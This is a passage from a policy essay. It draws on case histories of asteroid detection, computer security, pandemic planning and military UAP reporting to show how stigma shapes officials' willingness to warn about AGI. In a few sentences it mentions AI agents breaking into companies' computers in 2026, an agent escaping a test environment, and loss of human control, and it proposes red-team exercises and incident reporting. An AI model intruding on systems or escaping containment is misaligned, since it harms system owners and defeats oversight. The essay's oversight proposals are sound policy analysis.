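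In March 1998, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. Time's *Asteroids* reported that White House insiders joked that the asteroid was "Ken Starr's backup plan", after the prosecutor investigating President Clinton. At a House hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for paying too little attention to asteroids. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about impacts, opened that summer. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on asteroid searches and opened an office for them. It aimed to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years.

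Officials made the jokes in the same few months that NASA increased its efforts. The lower price of the search probably also helped. In 1992 the detection workshop proposed spending $50 million on new telescopes and about $10 million a year to run them. By 1998 astronomers thought about $4 million a year might be enough to reach the goal in 20 years, not counting upgrades and the Air Force telescopes they hoped to use.

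The survey also had the unusual advantage of reducing the danger it looked for. Astronomers can usually calculate decades ahead whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, so each large one they find and rule out removes part of the unknown risk. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that the survey had already cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophe by more than half. He put each person's annual risk of dying in an impact at about one in a million, similar to the risk of dying on a return flight. With 6.2 billion people alive, this comes to an average of about 6,000 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. Chapman had put the average in the hundreds, so the estimates differed about tenfold even though asteroid orbits are predictable.

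In 2005 Congress named a law after Brown and told NASA to look for asteroids down to 140 metres across, but funding again lagged. *Defending Planet Earth*, a National Academies report described in *Defending Planet Earth from Asteroid and Comet Strikes* (2010), found that NASA couldn't meet the new target unless Congress paid for it. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured roughly 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. By then the lack of preparation had become the embarrassment. The next month NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, told a House hearing that the agency was still 20 years from the target, according to The Washington Times (2013). Asked what the country could do about an asteroid heading for New York in three weeks, he answered "Pray", and Courthouse News' *Congress Wrestles With Problems, Costs, of 'City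 Destroyer' Asteroids* opened with that reply.

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In September 2022, its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, shortening the orbit by about half an hour. Early in 2025, astronomers calculated that another asteroid, 2024 YR4, might hit the Earth in 2032. The estimated chance peaked at about 3%. The asteroid was some 60 metres across, and the possible impact sites included Bogotá and Mumbai, according to Washingtonian's *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth from Deadly Asteroids* (2025). Astronomers published the odds as they rose, then ruled out a collision after more observations. Officials did not have to consider their reputations before mentioning the threat, because NASA now had staff whose job was to warn people about asteroids.

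Some people still don't take the asteroid threat seriously. *Planetary Defence*, a more recent legal study, quotes the lawyer James Green's complaint that "asteroid paranoia" on the internet makes it easy to dismiss impacts as a subject for science fiction fans. But Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers asteroids and comets the best handled of all risks to humanity's survival.

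### A president asks about a film

The risk of computer attack had a powerful sponsor almost from the start. On 4 June 1983, President Reagan watched the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, he described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fred Kaplan tells the story in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*.

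In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role, which alarmed members of Congress who didn't want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian systems. In 1987 Congress passed a law limiting that role. These members objected to the NSA having the power, and could do so without thinking the threat absurd.

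The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned about the weaknesses of shared computers since 1967. An official who repeated Ware's warning after 1983 might still have seemed to be borrowing from Hollywood. The resemblance did no harm in this case, because the president had seen the film and wanted to know more. A staff member who had raised the same scenario without being asked might have been received less well.

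### The Pentagon attacks itself

Reagan's directive didn't make the Pentagon's networks secure. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team of about 25 people played hostile hackers, using only equipment and software that anyone could get. The organisers had allowed two weeks, but the team broke into the Pentagon's networks within four days, and hardly any of the defenders noticed.

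After the exercise, a commander who doubted that hackers could harm the armed forces had to explain how they had got into his own computers. The exercise also showed that nobody was in charge of defending the networks as a whole, and in 1998 the Pentagon created a task force to do so. The exercise was not the only reason, because by then the Pentagon had also dealt with a real intrusion, which turned out to be the work of teenagers.

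Some people later overstated what Eligible Receiver had shown. The team carried out real attacks on military computers but only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines. The exercise was good evidence that the Pentagon's networks were insecure, but much weaker evidence that hackers could black out American cities.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Writers had warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a catastrophic computer attack, since the early 1990s. In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He was senior enough to say this without needing others to protect him, and his department stood to gain money and authority if people believed him.

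The political scientist Thomas Rid had already made the best-known case against such talk in an article, later expanded into a book, called "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". He started from Carl von Clausewitz's account, in which an act of war is violent or potentially violent, is a means to an end, and has a political purpose. Rid argued that no known computer attack met all three conditions. The attacks on record were sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers. He took these attacks seriously but thought calling them war led governments to misunderstand them.

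Critics replied that force can count as war without killing anyone. Both sides can cite later events. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and in 2017 Russia's NotPetya attack did billions of dollars of damage to companies worldwide. Neither attack looked much like Pearl Harbor. An official could have been right to warn about computer attack and still have lost credibility with a well-informed colleague by using Panetta's phrase.

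### What AGI has instead

By late 2026, the probabilities of AGI scenarios were much less well grounded than those of asteroid impacts. Astronomers can estimate impact rates by counting asteroids and craters on the Moon, but there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate a rate of catastrophe. Expert estimates of catastrophe therefore differ far more than Chapman's and Morrison's did, and collecting more observations, as astronomers do, would not resolve the disagreement.

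The asteroid and AGI cases are more alike in having visible demonstrations. When AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, officials gained a real event to cite instead of a film. But the comet that hit Jupiter was the same kind of event that astronomers warned could happen on Earth. A break-in by AI agents is a smaller event than a permanent loss of human control, and a sceptic can accept that the break-ins happened while doubting that they lead to such a loss.

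AGI seems to be furthest behind on the kind of evidence that changed minds at the Pentagon. The incidents of 2026 mostly embarrassed AI companies, and no government department has published results from its own version of Eligible Receiver for an AGI scenario. The analyst's department could authorize a team to direct AI agents against its own networks and see how far they got. If the agents reached the deputy secretary's email, he would probably read her page on AI-enabled attacks, though he might still cross out her reference to a million programmers.

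## Case history: pandemic and bioterrorism planning

When American officials began to plan for the next pandemic, the influenza of 1918 and 1919, which killed tens of millions of people, was still within living memory. The planners therefore rarely had to persuade anybody that the danger was real. They got into trouble for other reasons, most famously in 1976, when the pandemic they had prepared for did not come.

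### The price of a false alarm

Early in 1976 a swine flu virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey. One died, 13 fell ill and up to 500 seem to have been infected without falling ill. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), recommended offering a vaccine to the whole country before the next winter, and President Ford agreed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs what followed. The programme vaccinated more than 40 million people in two and a half months, but no epidemic came. In December the government suspended it to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that is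 roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

Sencer's staff had seen the danger to themselves. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that a pandemic could wreck the agency, but that if none came, people would accuse it of wasting money and "crying wolf". Fear of blame also gave officials a reason to act. A colleague from another agency asked Sencer to imagine how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Nobody in this part of the story seems to have laughed at the threat. When an official described it at the health secretary's staff meeting, the participants started telling stories about 1918.

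Most members of the committee that advised Sencer privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. If they were right, vaccinating everyone would look unnecessary at least four times out of five, even if it was a sensible precaution, so an official who acts on a risk of that size will probably look foolish.

The members didn't tell one another these figures, because they considered them personal judgements rather than science. According to the chapter *Reflections* in Neustadt and Fineberg's report, Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give a number. The president heard only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so he had no grounds for changing course as months passed without another outbreak. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and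 nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once and made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak, which would have made a false alarm much less damaging. The analyst could likewise ask her deputy secretary to agree on what evidence about AGI would justify action, which he could do without believing in the million programmers.

At the end of January 1977, Califano's team decided to replace Sencer. *Califano Comes In*, another chapter of the report, says they felt he had been director too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. On 4 February an undersecretary told him privately that the department would replace him in due course. Three days later the news leaked during a televised meeting about flu vaccines, and Califano took Sencer aside to talk in view of the press. Almost everyone assumed Califano had just fired him to distance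 himself from the programme. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Other health officials may therefore have learned to fear false alarms more than the real reasons for replacing him justified.

Sencer later ran New York City's health department during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, but the obituary by Stobbe (2011), *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died*, still described his career as tainted. The programme also took an emotional toll on the people who had worked on it. More than a year later, Neustadt and Fineberg saw their cheeks flush and heard their voices crack when they talked about it. When talk of an overdue pandemic returned, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, by Sencer and his former colleague Millar, offered their experience as a guide to the pitfalls.

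### Dark Winter

In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. A former CIA director and a serving governor also took part. In the scenario, vaccine ran short and the participants heard that a million people might eventually die. Critics later objected that the designers had assumed smallpox would spread much faster than it usually had.

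An exercise like this lets officials discuss an unlikely disaster without claiming that they expect it. Eminent players also help, since few people would laugh at a staff member for attending a meeting with Nunn. But the anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators that autumn, which killed five people, did more to get the subject taken seriously than the exercise could have. Congress then greatly increased spending on defence against biological weapons.

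The new priority also led to a false alarm. From early 2003 the government tried to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox in case of a terrorist attack, but only about 40,000 volunteered. Many of the others presumably thought the vaccine's side effects were a bigger risk to them than an attack.

### A plan for closing schools

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, while a dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia. That November he published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, most of which it provided. Officials who raised a pandemic scenario could therefore point to the president's own concern if anyone questioned them.

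It was harder to win support for the remedy. Rajeev Venkayya, Bush's special assistant for biodefence, was looking for unconventional thinkers, and the White House recruited Richard Hatchett, a cancer doctor who had advised it on biodefence, and Carter Mecher, an intensive-care doctor with almost no background in pandemic policy. Lipton and Steinhauer's *The untold story of the birth of social distancing* describes how the two men tried to work out what the government could do before a vaccine existed. One early clue came from a school project in which Laura Glass, the 14-year-old daughter of a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, had modelled the social contacts at her high school. She and her father then used the model to study a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, and found that half of the population caught the disease if schools stayed open, but only 500 people did if schools closed.

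Models depend on their assumptions, so the planners also looked at history. Mecher's team compared 17 American cities during the 1918 flu pandemic, and a separate team, led by the historian Howard Markel and Martin Cetron of the CDC, compared 43. In 2007, both teams reported that cities that acted early and used several measures at once, such as closing schools and banning gatherings, had fewer deaths.

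When Hatchett and Mecher first presented the plan, senior officials responded with scepticism and "a degree of ridicule", in Lipton and Steinhauer's words. Markel remembered people rudely telling his side to shut up. But Lipton and Steinhauer were writing in April 2020, when the planners seemed to have won the argument, and people tend to exaggerate such stories over time. The hostility also didn't last long enough to stop the plan. Others in the Bush administration encouraged the two men to continue, and in February 2007 the CDC adopted their approach as official policy.

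### Henderson's objections

The plan's best-known critic was D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. In 2006 he published his objections with three colleagues, including Thomas Inglesby and Tara O'Toole. They doubted that large-scale quarantine would do much against influenza, and expected the measures to disrupt communities and perhaps cause serious economic harm. Henderson thought teenagers would leave home and meet at the mall, poor children would miss school lunches, and nurses with children at home would struggle to get to work. He preferred to treat the sick and develop a vaccine as fast as possible.

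Inglesby and O'Toole had helped design Dark Winter, and Henderson had founded the centre where they did it, so they clearly didn't find mass death from disease too far-fetched to discuss. They disagreed with the planners about whether the remedy would work and how much harm it would do. These questions could be investigated, and the CDC responded by doing more research and surveying community leaders. Later experience didn't entirely vindicate the planners. Long school closures during COVID-19 set many children back, so the critics were right to worry about the harm, whatever one thinks of the benefits.

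Some criticism was about who had proposed the plan. Patheos' *The Origins of Social Distancing* quotes the economist Jeffrey Tucker, a critic of lockdowns, who dismissed Hatchett and Mecher as "not even epidemiologists". Their lack of credentials is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence that 43 cities' death records are wrong.

In 2006, officials already accepted that a pandemic could kill millions, but people laughed at the proposed response because telling Americans to stay at home sounded medieval. Similarly, an official today may find it fairly safe to say that AI could escape human control but much less safe to suggest shutting down data centres. Anyone measuring the stigma around AGI should therefore ask about the danger and the proposed remedies separately.

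### Abolished or merged?

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, President Obama's National Security Council (NSC) created a directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the government, and John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, reorganised the NSC staff. People still disagree about how to describe the reorganisation.

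Beth Cameron, the first head of the White House pandemic office, wrote in March 2020 that Trump had closed it. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* also describes the office as dissolved. Tim Morrison, who ran the enlarged directorate that took over its work, replied to Cameron that Bolton had merged three overlapping teams to shrink a bloated staff, and that the biodefence experts had carried on with their jobs.

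These accounts are mostly compatible. Many of the staff and duties remained, but pandemics no longer had a separate office or a senior official who worked only on them. It is hard to know whether that slowed the response to COVID-19. Neither side claims that anyone in 2018 thought pandemics were silly.

The administration went on to run a large pandemic exercise, Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services led from January to August 2019. It involved 19 federal agencies and 12 states, and its scenario was a new flu virus from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described officials unsure who was in charge and a government without a ready source of money for the response. Planners had been free to imagine almost exactly the kind of disaster that began a few months later, but by then the government had fixed few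 of the problems they had found.

### The officials who warned in 2020

In January 2020, Mecher was still working for the Department of Veterans Affairs. He shared his fears about the new coronavirus in an email chain of officials and outside experts called "Red Dawn", after the 1984 film. On 28 January he reminded the group that they had made fun of him for wanting to close schools, and said he now wanted to close universities too. The email is good contemporary evidence that colleagues had teased him, perhaps affectionately, and that the teasing hadn't stopped him from speaking up. But he was writing to people who mostly shared his interests, and few members of the public knew what he thought.

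On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, that the only question was when, and that disruption to daily life might be severe. Share prices fell sharply that day. Trump was furious and reportedly threatened to fire her, and the next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. She soon stopped appearing at regular public briefings, but she kept her post and left the agency in 2021, under President Biden. She later became dean of a leading school of public health.

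Rick Bright led the federal agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies until the health department moved him to a narrower job in April 2020. In a whistleblower complaint, he said this was retaliation for pressing for masks and other supplies early in the year, and for resisting the wide use of malaria drugs that Trump had promoted. Trump called him a disgruntled employee. Bright had been in conflict with his superior since before the pandemic, so the department may have had other motives. According to his lawyers, the office that protects federal whistleblowers found reasonable grounds to believe his claim. He resigned that October, advised Biden's transition team, and settled with the department in 2021.

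Neither Messonnier nor Bright faced a giggle factor. Investors took Messonnier's warning seriously enough to sell their shares, which was one reason it angered the president. Both officials had contradicted what the White House wanted people to hear. Former officials described a similar problem to Sanger and Volz, saying that staff in 2026 feared getting ahead of Trump on AI. An analyst who worries only about sounding ridiculous may overlook the larger risk of angering political leaders, which could grow as people come to believe her.

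### Stigma, money or turnover

Stigma does not seem to have been the main obstacle to pandemic planning, since planners could get money and authority when people were frightened. Congress provided funding after the anthrax letters, the bird flu scare and the Ebola epidemic, but was less generous between crises. Federal emergency-preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before allowing for inflation. Officials also failed to replace most of the masks they had taken from the national stockpile during the mild flu pandemic of 2009.

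Turnover did similar damage. White House staff usually leave with the president who appointed them, and the next president's team has its own priorities. Bush's administration dropped a health-security post inherited from President Clinton, then restored it after the attacks of 2001. Obama's administration moved the work into other offices in 2009 and created a new directorate only after Ebola. Presidents of both parties did this, so partisanship doesn't explain it very well either.

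Stigma could still have had some effect on funding and staffing. The budget for a subject that colleagues find slightly odd may be easier to cut, and a talented official may prefer to work on something else. But in this history the ridicule concerned one proposal and lasted perhaps a year, while the shortages of money and experienced staff recurred. If AGI follows the same pattern, an alarming incident could free officials to speak and lead to a new office, which could be empty a few years later.

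### After COVID-19

After COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, nobody could call a pandemic science fiction. In 2022, with bipartisan support, Congress required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office under Biden, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it grew to more than 20 experts. Six were left when Trump returned in January 2025, and all had gone by the end of June. Gerald Parker, who led the NSC's biosecurity work, resigned in July.

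The White House's pandemic preparedness office stood empty for about a year. In July 2026, as Ebola spread in central Africa, the White House put Sara Brenner, a doctor and an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in charge of it. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reported two employees, down from 15 in 2024. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* reported only Brenner, with her colleague Rachel Idowu working on the same threats at the National Security Council. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records showing which plans the government was now using, because the administration had reportedly abandoned the earlier ones.

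One possible explanation is partisan coding, in which people come to read a view as a sign of party loyalty. Neustadt and Fineberg were sure that party politics didn't drive the 1976 programme, and Fineberg repeated years later, in an interview with WNYC Studios, that they had found no political motive. It would be much harder to say that about health policy since COVID-19. *White House isn’t ready to nominate a new CDC director* (Goodman and Cancryn, 2026) reports that Susan Monarez, whom the Senate confirmed as CDC director in 2025, testified that Kennedy had dismissed her after 29 days for refusing to rubber-stamp changes to vaccine policy. Shortly after she took office, a gunman who distrusted vaccines had fired more than 180 rounds at the agency's headquarters and killed a police officer, giving staff there reason to fear for their safety as well as their careers.

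But the political coding doesn't follow party lines neatly. *‘We just need someone who’s not crazy’* (Cancryn and Owermohle, 2026) reports that by the time the Republican White House chose another CDC director, it wanted somebody conventional. It picked Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general with a long record of running vaccination programmes. Her nomination won praise in Congress, while a prominent vaccine critic called it "a slap in the face to the medical freedom base". In *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*, Robert Malone, a well-known critic of COVID-19 vaccines, makes a conservative case for keeping the pandemic office. He compares readiness for biological threats to military readiness and distinguishes it from intervening in people's lives.

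Vaccines and lockdowns therefore seem to have become much more partisan than the idea that another pandemic may come. As in 2006, discussing the remedies is riskier than discussing the threat. An official can probably still warn about bird flu without seeming to take a side, but she may find it hard to do the same when recommending a vaccine.

Ordinary neglect could also largely explain why the office was empty. The administration was cutting staff across the government. The Straits Times reports that the CDC's union estimated the agency had lost about a quarter of its workforce, and that a White House spokesman denied that any of this had weakened the country's defences. The White House restaffed the pandemic office once there was an outbreak, as earlier administrations had done.

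The recovery was fragile. In the second half of 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed no coordinator for global health security and no head of the CDC's influenza division. On 30 November Kennedy announced that Brenner would become acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). She had led the pandemic office for about five months.

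## Case history: reporting unidentified aerial phenomena

The US government made it official policy to stop the ridicule of sightings of unidentified objects in the sky, and it has published counts of those sightings since 2021. It seems never to have adopted such a policy for asteroids or school closures, so this case is the closest thing to a test of whether a government can deliberately reduce a stigma.

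A pilot who reports an unidentified object is saying only that she couldn't identify it. It could be a balloon, a drone or a fault in her radar. The Air Force adopted the term "unidentified flying object" (UFO) in the 1950s as a sober replacement for "flying saucer", but to many people it means an alien spacecraft. Officials later switched to "unidentified aerial phenomena" (UAP), and Congress then changed "aerial" to "anomalous" to cover objects in space and under water. The latest name is arguably less neutral. In 2022 UAP were defined as airborne objects that nobody could immediately identify, but the current definition requires behaviour that isn't readily understood from what observers see or sensors record.

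The government had helped create the stigma. Public's *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video That A Federal Agent Testified*, which argues for more disclosure, traces official ridicule to a 1953 CIA panel that recommended debunking UFO reports. The panel worried that too many false sightings could clog the channels needed to warn of a Soviet attack.

### What pilots feared

In July 2023 Ryan Graves, a former Navy fighter pilot who runs the advocacy group Americans for Safe Aerospace, told a House subcommittee that pilots needed a way to report sightings without fearing for their jobs. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) quotes him as saying that repercussions could come from management or through a "physical check", presumably the medical examination that pilots must pass to keep flying. A pilot who describes something that seems impossible gives a doctor a reason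 to ask about her eyesight or mental health, and one bad result could ground her.

David Fravor, a retired Navy commander, testified at the same hearing about an object he saw off California in 2004. He told the members he "wasn't a UFO person", according to Stars and Stripes (2023), so 19 years later he still wanted to distance himself from people who were. Fravor has said that shipmates teased him at the time, but he continued his Navy career.

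The hearing produced better evidence that pilots fear reporting UAP than that they are punished for it. The House Oversight Committee states that pilots who reported UAP had faced severe retaliation, but the witness it quotes in support is David Grusch, a former intelligence officer. He said that he and some colleagues had suffered for pursuing the subject inside the government, where he had looked into alleged secret programmes. In the remarks the committee quotes, Graves doesn't name a pilot who lost a job or a medical certificate. He estimated that pilots report only about 5% of sightings, based on his conversations with pilots. But Graves heads an advocacy group, and the pilots who talk to him may be unusually likely not to have reported their sightings.

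### From a Navy form to a standing order

The Navy gave its aviators a standard way to report sightings in 2019, and the Air Force adopted it the next year. Navy aviators already had a mundane term, "range fouler," for some of these objects. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2022 Annual Report on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena* lists the term for UAP that interrupt training or other planned activity in military airspace. A pilot could therefore report a disrupted exercise without bringing up aliens.

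In June 2021 the same office published a preliminary assessment of 144 reports. The office named stigma as an obstacle to collecting data, citing pilots and analysts who described colleagues disparaging people who saw, reported or tried to discuss UAP. It also thought the stigma had weakened as senior scientists, officers and intelligence officials began to take the subject seriously in public.

Congress then passed two laws. The first, in December 2021, required a permanent office with procedures for timely and consistent reporting, and the Pentagon opened the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in July 2022. The second, in December 2022, created a secure channel for disclosures and prohibited reprisals against people who used it. Its online version is mainly for people who claim direct knowledge of secret government UAP programmes, so it does little for a pilot who has seen a strange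 light. In the year to May 2025, 262 people used it, and AARO thought seven of them had claims worth an interview.

A May 2023 order from the Joint Staff may have mattered more to pilots. It required the services and combatant commands to report every UAP incident within 96 hours, according to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024). Colleagues can't conclude much about a pilot's character from a report the pilot was ordered to make, and staying silent now breaks the rules.

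NASA published an independent study of UAP in September 2023. Its 16-member panel said that stigma was discouraging reports and suggested collecting them through the confidential system that airline pilots already use to report safety problems. The panel hoped that NASA's good name would reduce the stigma. But a respected sponsor can evidently attract some of the stigma itself. Some panel members had received online abuse, and partly for that reason NASA at first wouldn't name its new director of UAP research.

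Airline pilots benefited less than military ones. Graves complained that commercial aviation hadn't learned from the military's changes. In November 2024, retired rear admiral Gallaudet (2024) was still asking Congress for a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up UAP reporting procedures.

### What the counts show

The official accounts cover periods of very different lengths, and some include many reports of older events. The last column of this table therefore shows the number of events that happened within each period, divided by the period's length.

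| Account | Period ends | New reports | About events in the period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | March 2021 | 144 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | August 2022 | 366 | 247 | 14 |
| Fiscal 2023 | April 2023 | 291 | 274 | 34 |
| Fiscal 2024 | June 2024 | 757 | 485 | 37 |
| Fiscal 2025 | May 2025 | 319 | 284 | 24 |

The first row covers 17 years, most of them without a standard reporting form, and most of its reports came from the last two years. Even so, monthly reports clearly rose a great deal after 2021. ODNI attributed the rise partly to reduced stigma and partly to a better understanding of the threats that UAP might pose, but it didn't measure either.

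The best evidence for reduced stigma is that ODNI's 2022 account includes 119 late reports of events from before March 2021. These sightings had already happened, so busier skies and better sensors can't explain the delay. Some reports probably came from people who had once thought it safer to say nothing. But ODNI describes the reports as "discovered or reported" late, so others may already have been in files.

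The rise in fiscal 2023 is harder to interpret. The *Fiscal Year 2023 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (ODNI and Department of Defense, 2023) attributes it to closer links between agencies and doesn't repeat the claim about stigma. In February 2023, during the same period, the United States also shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon and then three other objects. Those events gave pilots a respectable reason to report odd objects, and the military adjusted its radars to detect smaller and slower ones.

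The jump to 757 reports was mostly a backlog, so it is weak evidence that the policy worked. The FAA supplied 392 of them when it gave AARO all its UAP reports since 2021. Excluding older events, the monthly rate rose by only about a tenth, even though the 96-hour order had just taken effect.

Reports then fell by more than a third, according to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. The FAA backlog doesn't explain the drop, because the monthly rate still falls from about 28 to 21 if all FAA reports are left out of both years. AARO gives no reason. Pilots may have learned to recognise satellites, lost interest, or once again become more reluctant to report. In the same year, reports of drones near American nuclear sites rose from 18 to 50. A guard who reports a drone doesn't risk ridicule, so perhaps some people had begun to use that word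 for things they would once have called unidentified.

The number of reports alone can't show whether pilots are seeing more objects or reporting a larger share of them. Researchers could separate the two by surveying pilots anonymously every few years about how many odd objects they had seen and how many they had reported. Suppose pilots in the first survey had seen 200 objects and reported 10, and the same number of pilots in a later survey had seen 300 and reported 60. Reports would have risen sixfold, but sightings would have grown by only half, while the share reported would have quadrupled from 5% to 20%. Nobody seems to have published such a survey from before 2019, so it is too late to learn how much of the early rise in reports came from reduced stigma.

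### Balloons, satellites and a jet pack

The 2021 assessment explained only one of its 144 cases, as a large deflating balloon. Of the 366 reports added in 2022, an initial review classed 195 (53%) as unremarkable, including 163 that looked like balloons, but didn't count them as resolved. DefenseScoop noted that the public report for fiscal 2023 omitted the number of cases AARO had resolved.

AARO had traced 292 of the 757 new reports (39%) to ordinary objects by the time it published its fiscal 2024 account. For fiscal 2025 the figure was 114 of 319 (36%). AARO also closed 256 older cases that year, largely because new modelling software let it recognise sunlight flashing off satellites. All 370 resolved cases had ordinary causes, including a rocket launch and a man wearing a jet pack.

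Most of the remaining cases lack enough data to identify the object. In each of the last two accounts, AARO judged that about 3% of the new reports deserved further study by scientists or intelligence agencies. It has found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology.

A report can be useful even when the object is ordinary, because commanders would rather hear a false alarm than miss a real intruder. In one case from 2021, military personnel saw five evenly spaced lights and thought that aircraft might be entering restricted airspace. Investigators concluded that the lights were airliners up to 300 nautical miles away, farther than the observers had thought.

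### Publicity in 2026

AARO released its fiscal 2025 account in July 2026, more than a year after the period it covers (DefenseScoop, 2026). The official series therefore ends before a surge of publicity in 2026. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported in *Pentagon allows current, former personnel to disclose UFO information* that President Trump pledged in February 2026 to release government files on UAP and extraterrestrial life. In May the Pentagon opened a website for the files at WAR.GOV/UFO, an address that used "UFO" although officials had said "UAP" for years.

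On 14 September the Pentagon waived the secrecy agreements of current and former personnel who disclose UAP information to the team that runs the release. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Offers ‘Targeted Legal Relief’ for UAP Whistleblowers* reports that people had feared prosecution and losing their security clearances, and that the announcement offers nothing to those who have already suffered retaliation.

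This attention could make pilots more or less willing to report. A pilot may feel safer reporting a strange object when the president has taken an interest. But the seventh batch of files included drawings of "Skinwalkers", shape-changing creatures that witnesses claimed to have seen at a ranch in Utah, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Releases Seventh Batch of Declassified UAP Files*. A pilot who wants to report a possible drone may not want her report in the same collection. If the next count is higher, publicity could explain the increase, so it will be hard to tell whether pilots are any less embarrassed.

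### University faculty

Professors care about tenure and reputation. In *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* (2023), Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed 1,460 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities. About 19% said that they or someone close to them had seen something that might count as UAP. About 37% had at least some interest in researching the subject, but hardly any had done so.

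Some respondents mentioned ridicule or damage to their careers as a reason to avoid the subject. Many also said they would be more likely to study UAP if funding were available or if a reputable scholar in their field went first. Reputational herding predicts the answer about a reputable scholar, but the answer about funding suggests that some respondents were held back by a lack of money rather than fear of stigma. Even without stigma, a professor with no grant and no good data has reason to study something else.

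Yingling and colleagues invited roughly 40,000 people to take their survey, and fewer than 4% did, so it can't show how common either the curiosity or the fear is. It is still decent evidence that a fair number of academics are privately curious about UAP.

### What AGI reporting could borrow

The military's reporting system would work almost unchanged for AI incidents. An official who sees an AI agent break out of a test environment has made an observation, just like a pilot who sees an unidentified object. She could use a standard form to report within 96 hours what the agent did, which records show it and who else was watching, without having to say what the incident meant for humanity.

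Raising an AGI scenario is riskier than reporting a sighting because the scenario is a forecast. A pilot whose object turns out to be a balloon hasn't made a mistake, because she only said that she didn't recognise it. If an analyst gives the million programmers a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, colleagues can hold that number against her for years before anyone knows what happened. Her forecast may also imply that the government should do something expensive, whereas a sighting usually calls only for an investigation.

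Some of the measures could still help the analyst. An agency could require every office to submit one unlikely but very damaging scenario a year, with a probability and a list of evidence that would change it. She would then be raising her concern because the agency had asked for it. Some offices would treat the requirement as a formality, but she would still have a way to submit the page.

A neutral name might help for a while, but "UFO" was once neutral too, and the administration's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", sounds more like science fiction than "AI" does. Legal protection would help an official contest a demotion or a transfer, but it would do little if her supervisor stopped inviting her to meetings. An open channel for warnings about AGI would probably attract many irrelevant messages, as AARO's did.

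A senior sponsor is probably the easiest part to copy. The intelligence director's office encouraged pilots to report UAP without suggesting that the objects were alien. A cabinet secretary could ask staff for AGI scenarios while doubting every one of them. The department could also survey staff anonymously before the request and again a year later to find out whether they had become more willing to speak. The Pentagon's counts can't show this about pilots.

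## Official documents: the words governments use for AGI

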